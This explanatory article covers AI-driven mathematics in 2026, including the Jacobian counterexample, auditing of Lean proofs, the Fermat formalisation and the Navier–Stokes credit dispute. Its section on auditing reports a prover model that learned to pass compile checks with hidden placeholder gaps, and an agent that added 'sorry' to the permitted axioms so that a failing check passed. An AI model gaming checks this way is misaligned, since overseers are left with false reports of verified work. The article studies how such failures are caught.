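Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can recover the starting point. Anyone can check this by substitution. At the second point, for instance, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The formula can be checked regardless of who or what found it, so it is convincing in the same way as the factors 83 and 97 of 8051.

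Buzzard said in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) that somebody had checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, repeated the check independently in Isabelle. They also obtained counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remained open.

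Mathew accepted that the example was correct but told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Andy Jiang, also with the help of AI, offered a geometric explanation a day after the announcement, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). The day after that, Terence Tao published his own explanation in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

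Tao started with multiplying polynomials. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the roots can go in the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three pairs of factors to the same cubic. But if we change the cubic slightly, each root moves only slightly, so we can still tell which one came from the linear factor. Multiplication can thus be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs.

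A linear factor and a quadratic factor have five coefficients together. Tao imposed two conditions on them, which left a three-dimensional set of factor pairs. He then had to show that three unrestricted numbers could describe every pair in this set, with polynomials converting the numbers to coefficients and back. He proved this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

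Other mathematicians quickly extended the result. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of examples, announced on 20 July, and Speyer with another geometric explanation three days later. Gao discloses at the start of the paper that the main idea was his and that Claude helped with the proofs and the writing.

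### Zeros of the zeta function and OpenAI's ten results

Anthropic's next result concerned the zeta function, whose zeros describe how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and in August an unreleased version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

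Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half while he sent little more than encouragement. The proof combines several recent papers with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. One step uses two totals to show that many quantities cannot be zero. By the simplest inequality of this kind, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers are not zero.

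OpenAI announced ten results, with Lean proofs, around the start of August. Each was on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The number of failures does not affect the proofs, but without it the model's ability is hard to judge, as Wood had said of the unit distance result.

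One of the ten concerns a colouring problem. We colour the line between every two points with one of k colours, and we want as many points as possible without forming a triangle of a single colour. With two colours we can have five points, if we arrange them in a ring and colour the lines between neighbours red and the other lines blue. We can then replace each of the five points with a copy of any colouring that works and uses other colours. Two extra colours therefore let us have at least five times as many points, so the maximum grows at least exponentially with k. OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than any exponential. Gowers had once worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

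### The first working norms

By August 2026, those announcing such results had formed a few habits, including searching the literature before calling a result new. OpenAI had failed to do this in October 2025. Anthropic says that Claude downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved its result on the zeros.

Some companies and researchers also published enough of the process for readers to judge what people had contributed. OpenAI released a shortened record of its model's reasoning on the unit distance problem. Anthropic released detailed transcripts of the work on the zeta function, including Sumner's messages. Acuaviva and Acuaviva, who used ChatGPT to prove five theorems about Banach spaces, put the original outputs online.

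Companies also asked outside experts to read the proofs. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined Claude's paper on the zeros "on short notice", and Goldston had co-written some of the work it built on. Copies of Claude had already refereed one another's work, but that was not enough by itself. *Nature* reported that language models used as checkers missed many errors and flagged some that did not exist. Claude and a staff member therefore also produced a Lean proof, although such proofs must themselves be audited.

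Finally, people were expected to explain the result. Alpöge and Ralph Furman wrote a short note for experts on Claude's proof, much as the nine mathematicians had done for the unit distance problem. Tao had argued in April that the bottleneck was shifting from finding proofs to explaining them, which he called digestion. Dahlgren quotes Tao's prediction in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* that mathematicians would stop counting "raw" proofs as solutions.

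These habits were voluntary and people followed them unevenly. In June, 16 researchers had published the Leiden Declaration, which called for firmer standards on transparency, attribution and peer review.

Tao also keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate lists for solutions that AI produced largely alone, solutions that AI and people reached together, literature searches, and formalisations. It marks whether each result is complete, partial or wrong, and whether someone later found an earlier solution in the literature. Tao warns that the problems vary greatly in difficulty and that people seldom report failures, so the number of successes is a poor measure of AI's ability. Weil's ten "solutions" would have counted as literature searches under this classification.

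### What kind of mathematics was this?

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published on 12 August 2026, Gowers observed that nearly all the most famous results from language models were examples or counterexamples. He did not attribute this to models having a special talent for finding them, since most proofs also involve searching for something, such as a useful intermediate statement.

He thought this was because models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. These strengths help when the best method is to try standard examples or pick an object at random, but they help less when a researcher has to judge whether an unfinished approach is worth pursuing, an ability he called a "nose". When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced a question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after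 five such claims had led to no progress. He thought models might have trouble learning this judgement from published proofs, which leave out the dead ends.

Some of the evidence fits his account. Experts often told him that a solution had amazed them until they saw that a person would have found it with a suitable hint. The Jacobian example fits less well. Tao calculated that a random search would have to satisfy about 1,299 equations at once, so Claude must have had some way of narrowing the possibilities. Arul Shankar, who also co-wrote the companion paper, read the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem and found that it moved quickly through many ideas, then worked "quite methodically" once it reached the right one, which suggests at least a limited sense of which ideas are promising.

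Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought to try and led to a flurry of further work. He expected models to reach that level quite soon, and wrote that his post might soon be of interest mainly as a record of how things stood in early August 2026.

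## How formal proofs written by AI are audited, and how they can mislead

By August 2026, AI companies were publishing Lean proofs alongside their main mathematical results. Readers of such a proof have to make sure that the kernel checked all of it and that the theorem it accepted is the one they care about. Lean lets authors invent notation, write their own proof-finding programs and add axioms. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online checking service for Lean, points out that these features give a file many ways to compile without errors and still not prove what its author intended.

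### A theorem with a misleading name

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. This Lean theorem appears to prove it:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : Nat) : ∃ p q : Nat,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hp'⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)
  obtain ⟨q, hq, hq'⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
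  exact ⟨p, q, by omega, by omega, hp', hq', by omega, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that for every N there exist two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q ≤ 2. The other three lines prove it by taking any prime p above N and then any prime q above p.

Suppose N is 20, p is 23 and q is 29. Then p − q should be −6, but p and q are natural numbers, and when Lean subtracts natural numbers it gives 0 if the answer would be negative. Since 0 is at most 2, the condition p − q ≤ 2 holds. The theorem is therefore no stronger than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. If we replace the condition with q = p + 2, we get the real twin prime conjecture, and the proof fails.

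The kernel correctly accepts `twin_primes`, because the statement is true. An auditor could rebuild the file, list its axioms and run it through another kernel without finding anything wrong, since those steps catch other failures.

### Rebuilding the proof from source

Auditors start by compiling the proof again from its source code on their own machine. Lean saves compiled files to avoid repeating work, and those files can be out of date. In the project that *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes, Lean sometimes loaded the compiled version of an earlier attempt and listed that attempt's axioms instead of the new one's. The AI agent that judged the proofs therefore had instructions to delete the old files first. It also had no permission to edit Lean code, so it could not repair a proof it was supposed to assess.

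If agents can change the checking tools as well as the proof, the auditor has to check both. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, produces a report with twelve items, including a private rebuild, whether anyone has altered the audit program, and who last edited the files.

### Placeholders and axioms

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. The line `theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` compiles with only a warning. Lean records that `wrong`, and every later theorem that uses it, depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of anything.

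An auditor can search the file for the word "sorry", but the command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it lists the axioms used anywhere in a theorem's dependencies. Most of Mathlib needs at most three standard axioms: that equivalent statements count as equal, that equivalent objects can be merged into one, and the axiom of choice. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) gave 659 problems from a university mathematics competition to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean. With a guided search and up to 128 attempts per problem, it produced proofs of 44 that compiled and passed a search for the word "sorry". An audit of the axioms each proof relied on rejected 19 of the 44 because they depended on `sorryAx`. The model had used `apply?`, a Lean command meant to search the library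 for a useful theorem. Because of a bug, the command could leave a gap in a proof without the usual sign of a placeholder.

These figures show that a model rewarded for producing files that compile can learn to produce files that compile but prove nothing. DeepSeek had already reported this behaviour. The figures don't mean that nearly half of AI-written Lean proofs are fake, because Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from the other two models they tested.

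An agent may also interfere with the audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in quantum computing, describes an automated repair session in which an agent that could not get a check to pass added "sorry" to the list of permitted axioms for two theorems. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and a further change restored the list and supplied the missing proof. This was the only such case in the project's records.

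Some proofs use compiled code to do a calculation quickly, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom because the kernel has not checked the calculation. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the risk in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which uses a bug in how Lean splits strings of text to produce a very short "proof" of the theorem. The bug was not in the kernel, and an axiom audit shows that the proof relies on compiled code.

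An author can also openly declare a missing result as an axiom. Jason Rute, an AI researcher who often writes on the Lean forum, could accept this for an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalise, but warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The audit does not list assumptions that an author writes into the theorem itself. For example, anyone can prove "if the twin prime conjecture is true, then it is true" without any axioms. *KAPPA*'s report therefore also lists which of a theorem's assumptions its proof uses, and a person has to decide whether they are acceptable.

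### Checking with an independent kernel

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. These programs can automate tedious steps, but a dishonest author could also use them to insert a theorem that the kernel never checked. Auditors can guard against this by exporting the finished proof and checking it with a kernel in a separate process. If somebody else wrote the second kernel, a mistake in the first is less likely to go unnoticed.

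That precaution became important in the summer of 2026, when people using AI found several faults in Lean's own kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin, helped by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one. A malicious program could use this fault to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get false proofs accepted by cruder methods.

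The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file contained no placeholder, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey, accepted it.

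The disproof was false, and *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains why. To check one complicated kind of definition, the kernel built a simplified copy. The copy left out any part of the definition that had no effect on the rest, so the kernel never checked that part. Someone could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, so Kumar could equally have "proved" the conjecture.

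On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but a different bug meant it failed to check a name elsewhere in the proof. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Kumar's proof passed the older version's check because the nonsense it hid from Lean's kernel was of a kind that nanoda wrongly accepted. He thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

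No serious theorem is known to have depended on the Collatz bug. Lean normally checks a definition before sending it to the kernel, and that check would have caught the error. To exploit the bug, an author had to write a program that bypassed this check, so a proof was very unlikely to use it by accident.

More faults followed. A page on a public test site for Lean kernels, Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, describes another contradiction that the official kernel still accepted in version 4.33.0. Replaying the proof in an affected kernel doesn't help, because the kernel makes the same mistake each time. Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he was not gloating over the Collatz affair, because people had found such bugs in Isabelle too.

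### Comparing the theorem with the question

Even a sound kernel may accept a theorem other than the one intended. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example. The first line tells Lean to read "+" as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is correct, since 1 × 0 is 0. It compiled, used no suspicious axioms and passed lean4checker, a tool that runs proofs through the kernel again. On request, Lean displayed the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

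Lean's developers wrote a tool called comparator for such cases. The auditor supplies a short challenge file that states the intended theorem, with "sorry" in place of its proof. Comparator checks that the submitted file proves exactly that theorem, using the same definitions and only permitted axioms. It then runs the exported proof through the kernel. Rute's example would fail because "+" in the challenge file means ordinary addition.

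People who search a project for "sorry" can mistake the placeholders in challenge files for gaps in the proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns against making this mistake with the ten proofs that OpenAI published in August, none of which has a placeholder in its main result.

Comparator relied on the faulty kernel, so it could not have stopped the false Collatz disproof by itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* advises anyone who must handle dishonest proofs to use the latest version of nanoda as well.

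Comparator would reject `twin_primes` if the challenge file stated the conjecture correctly. But if the same AI model wrote both files and misused subtraction in the same way, the two statements would match. For a famous problem, auditors can often take the statement from Mathlib or another library that experts have reviewed, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. For a new theorem, somebody has to write the challenge file and check it.

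### Reading the statement

People therefore have to read the final theorem and every definition it depends on. *MathlibLemma* (2026) lists common mistakes in formal statements, such as leaving out the condition that a set is nonempty or a function is continuous. Other statements are false because of how Lean handles edge cases. The subtraction in `twin_primes` is a similar mistake, but it made the theorem too easy to prove rather than false.

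A wrong definition can be worse. DeDeo and Duede recount an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes, in Isabelle. The steps followed the usual argument, but under the project's definition of "prime" there were no primes, so any claim about all primes, including the theorem, was trivially true. A simple test, such as proving that 7 is prime, would have exposed the mistake. Hales's team and the Liquid Tensor volunteers tested their definitions this way, but a definition can pass many tests and still be wrong in a case nobody tried.

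The best evidence on how often experts make such mistakes comes from Imperial College London. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements of the main theorems of 50 recent papers. They reviewed each statement by hand, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

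In another seven cases the formal statement was fine, but the published theorem left out an assumption and was false as printed. In one theorem, a certain positive number is at most a multiple of log ℓ, which is false when ℓ is 1 because log ℓ is then 0. Nearly all the omissions were trivial, and an expert reader would supply the missing condition without noticing.

People who knew both Lean and the mathematics missed errors in more than a fifth of the statements they reviewed. AI models were good at finding those errors, though, and nobody has reported another since the dataset's release in August. It is probably better to have both people and models check a statement than to rely on either alone, as long as people make the final decision.

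Some formal statements also take much more reading than others. Browning and colleagues considered 207 papers and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state formally. They formalised 36 of the 40 easiest but none of the 74 in the two hardest groups, because Mathlib lacked the definitions. If an AI system proves a theorem in one of those areas, it may have to write hundreds of new definitions, and someone will have to check them.

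### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard had started a community project to write one, and people expected it to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in August. They produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise contributed only occasional encouragement and advice on priorities.

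The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which split the proof into about 30,000 theorems. It checked each theorem individually, assuming that the results it depended on were true. This let many agents work at once, but it also meant that if theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass even though neither had been proved.

The platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved at about 10 pm on 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes an agent that told the team less than half an hour later that this was not yet the final test. The plan was to download all the theorems, compile them again elsewhere, and confirm that each one assumed only the three standard axioms and the results it had declared, and that no theorem depended on itself, even indirectly. The proof passed, and nanoda also accepted it. Comparator confirmed that its final statement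 matched the one in Mathlib.

The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and found several that were false. An hour and a half before the end, one agent realised that it had wrongly cancelled a multiplication and so approved a false lemma. On a 12-hour clock, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2, so cancelling the 2 would wrongly make 1 equal to 7. Mistakes like this could waste a lot of work, but they could not make the final theorem false, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

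### Errors in published proofs

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Browning and colleagues, whose figures run to 2 October, had still described it as unformalised. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had finished the formal version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

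Earlier formalisations had exposed similar errors. In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof while translating it into a form that computers can check, as David Wheeler noted in a post to the mailing list of the proof system Metamath. The error was soon fixed. The Flyspeck project found hundreds of small errors and one incomplete argument in the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

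Together, these cases suggest that mathematicians check important theorems fairly well. Published proofs contain many mistakes, but most are easy to repair because the main idea is sound. The same may not be true of papers that few people have read or used, and nobody has yet formalised a representative sample of those.

The individual steps of a formal proof are almost certainly correct, so a mistake is much more likely to be in the statement, a definition or an added axiom. An auditor has fewer places to look, but one mistake there can make the proof worthless, as it does for `twin_primes`.

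### Does a formal proof confirm the informal one?

Suppose mathematicians trust a long, clumsy proof of a theorem, and somebody proposes an elegant one that may contain a gap. If a program finds a formal proof by some other route, it confirms only that the theorem is true, which mathematicians already believed. To check the elegant argument, they need a formal proof that follows it. DeDeo and Duede therefore say that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one only if it adequately represents the same theorem and tracks the steps of the argument.

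Three kinds of evidence can suggest that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one: the two have a similar structure, the formal proof was written by following the informal one, or each helps to explain the other. None of this evidence is conclusive, so the formal proof's connection to the human argument remains uncertain even when the formal proof itself is certain.

In the Fermat proof, for example, the agents followed a well-known account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which is a reason to think the two proofs correspond. But part of the argument depends on work by Barry Mazur. After a human reviewer's remark, an agent reread the finished statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments it had used. It concluded that the formal proof followed one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that it believed people usually cite. If the agent was right, the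 formal proof confirms the theorem without testing the 1978 argument.

This may not matter to someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true, but hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem by 2026. Jeremy Avigad made this point about another theorem, on packing spheres in eight dimensions, after an AI company completed a formal proof that others had been working on. He called the formalisation by itself "close to worthless", because the people involved had wanted to understand the result better and build libraries for later work. The classification of finite simple groups is a stronger case for formal checking, since its proof runs to 15,000 pages and few people could hope to read it. The errors that Axiom Math reported in the published arguments also suggest that its agents were following those arguments quite closely.

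### Has the bottleneck only moved?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe proofs through a social process. DeMillo and Lipton thought the events of 2026 supported this view. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that formal proofs only move the work of checking elsewhere, because people must now check the definitions and trust the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. A single flaw in a shared library could let someone prove anything. They also see little use in knowing that a proof exists if nobody can read it.

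They are right to worry about definitions, as the 11 faulty statements from Imperial College show. They also predict that programs will always report failure for interesting theorems, because people will never finish correcting the definitions. But the Fermat proof had already succeeded when they wrote this. They also say people must trust the language model, although the kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it.

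DeMillo and Lipton blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure to catch the Collatz disproof. De Moura's account contradicts this, since Lean's kernel and nanoda had unrelated bugs in different places. He concluded that independent checking still works, because a false proof had to get past both kernels, but that people need up-to-date versions of each. The criticism applies better to another checker, lean4lean, which had copied the relevant part of Lean's kernel and had the same bug.

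Lean's developers have responded to the fear of a hidden flaw by promising more testing and more independently written kernels. They also have a good reply in the fact that once someone finds and fixes a bug, anyone can run existing proofs through the corrected kernel, whereas a human referee's check can't be rerun this way.

The complaint about the bottleneck is fairer when reviewers must judge more than correctness. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let AI agents work for a few weeks on optimisation and several areas of physical science, and estimated that they would need months to review the output. Lean could help them decide whether a theorem was true, but not whether it was new or useful. Checking correctness alone does take less work than before. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary by the software company noze on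 OpenAI's August results, notes that a reader who wants to check the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

So far, the false proofs that attracted attention have been easy to recognise once somebody looked. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* acknowledges that everyone who reviewed Kumar's file, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. The post is about a wager on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year, and the writer thinks one will.

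## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The argument that followed was mostly about credit. OpenAI had begun work only a week before publishing, after hearing a rumour about two mathematicians who had spent a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools.

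### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous rather than made of molecules, and they include viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a motion that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If it does not, it develops a singularity, or "blowup", in which the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations no longer describe a real fluid at a blowup.

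Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem as four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it. According to A and B, a fluid's motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. According to C and D, the motion can break down under some smooth outside force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats in every direction. OpenAI proved C and D. In its paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on a bounded region. The fluid's top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

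It is easy to choose a motion that blows up and work out what force would produce it, but hard to make that force smooth. As a toy example, suppose a single speed u grows at the rate u² − u + f, where u² stands for the fluid's effect on itself, −u for friction and f for the outside force. To make u infinite at time 1, we can try u = 1/(1 − t). Its growth rate is 1/(1 − t)², which equals u², so the force has to cancel the friction. But then f = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite too. If we try u = 1/(1 − t) + ½ instead, the infinite terms cancel and f is always ¼.

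In OpenAI's proof, a similar cancellation occurs throughout a whole fluid. The fluid spirals towards an axis, speeds up, and escapes along the axis in both directions. Whenever the time remaining falls to a hundredth, the core of this vortex shrinks to about a tenth of its width and length, and its speed rises about tenfold. The core's volume falls to about a thousandth and the square of its speed rises about 100-fold, so its kinetic energy falls to about a tenth. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

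Where the core meets the calmer fluid around it, this flow would still need a force that grows without limit. The proof therefore adds ripples in rings around the core. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, the vortex strengthens it, and viscosity eventually damps it. The momentum that the ripples carry cancels the part of the force that grows without limit, and further corrections remove what is left.

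C and D leave open what happens without a force, which some researchers regard as the deeper question. A force makes the problem easier because it can absorb any smooth error left over, whereas without one every term has to cancel exactly. An unforced singularity would also come from the fluid alone. Fefferman says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that a boundary may similarly help cause a singularity, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

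### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the strategy of using a force. Since 2013 most researchers looking for singularities had used computers to simulate a promising flow and then accounted for all possible errors. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation introduced methods that needed no computer.

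By 2023 the two had found singularities in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They combined infinitely many layers of flow, each with a smooth force. But the combined force was not smooth, so their method did not yet meet the conditions of the Clay problem.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach about a year before the dispute, with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who posted the Jacobian counterexample. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They verified the proof in Lean on 22 August. A language model had written the first version, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous proof he had ever read. He and Alpöge began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

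### OpenAI's run

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a false rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI tried to trace it. *The Navier-Stokes Week* (eChai Ventures, 2026) reproduces his conclusion that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new model since 28 August and then set groups of AI agents running on this model to work on every open Millennium problem. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove Navier–Stokes statements A and B, and others C and D. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, and nearly 100 agents found a blowup of the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours.

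Because of this success, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The informal proof is 166 pages long.

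The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

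### The calls of 6 September

Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, while the agents were still running. Alpöge had received tips that information about the pair's progress had reached the company. Buckmaster wrote that the rumour might be about the two of them, that they would soon post their work, and that their collaboration was personal and had no institutional backing. He did not name the problem they had solved. The mathematician replied that day that any details would help "to avoid competing", and offered computing time.

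On Sunday 6 September, Buckmaster spoke twice with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, and a colleague. Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had a proof for Navier–Stokes with a force. Bubeck says he was surprised that the pair had solved only the Euler problem. Alpöge was not on the calls, and Bubeck says Alpöge refused repeated requests to join.

Buckmaster describes two offers. In the first, OpenAI would publish its proof the day after the pair posted their Euler result. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and acknowledging that its model had found it. He says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Bubeck replied in a post, reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work.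 He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" because he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to author OpenAI's work.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Buckmaster makes his allegation directly after describing the proposed Navier–Stokes paper, while Bubeck's denial is about the Euler papers. The two men could agree on what Bubeck said and still disagree about whether it was fair. Bubeck adds that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster maintains that neither employer was officially involved.

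They also disagree about how the conversation ended. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?", which he took as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he retracted it at once. He says he was responding to "a litany of slander" and to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted with integrity, and that they had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest them for the Clay prize. Alpöge, who overheard part of the conversation, recalled that the prize was on offer only if he came off the paper. TNW points out that no independent party has tested either side's account.

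Buckmaster and Alpöge published results for the Euler equations and two related systems just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for the writing and called the Euler paper "AI slop". He said outside pressure had forced them to publish before they could spend the weeks it needed. OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later.

### Did OpenAI use the pair's work?

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour connected with the pair. They disagree about whether anything more specific reached the company or its model. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else he knew was trying to solve the Clay problem with a smooth force. He doubted that a model given only the problem statement would find that approach in a few days.

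This is weak evidence by itself, because statements C and D allow a force and OpenAI says it assigned them to separate groups of agents. But Buckmaster also says he was told on the calls that work had begun on the unforced problem. OpenAI's statement does not say when each group started, though the agents' logs could show this. If the groups working on C and D started later, what OpenAI had heard by then would matter.

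The similarity of the methods is more suggestive. At a press briefing described in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work could explain the similarity, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But when Alpöge began reading the proof, he said that so far it looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than the one they had published. He did not accuse OpenAI of having seen that other proof.

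Throughout the project, the pair had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked on the calls whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication or accessed any specific user data. It also said that "de-identified data" (user data without names or other identifying details) from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

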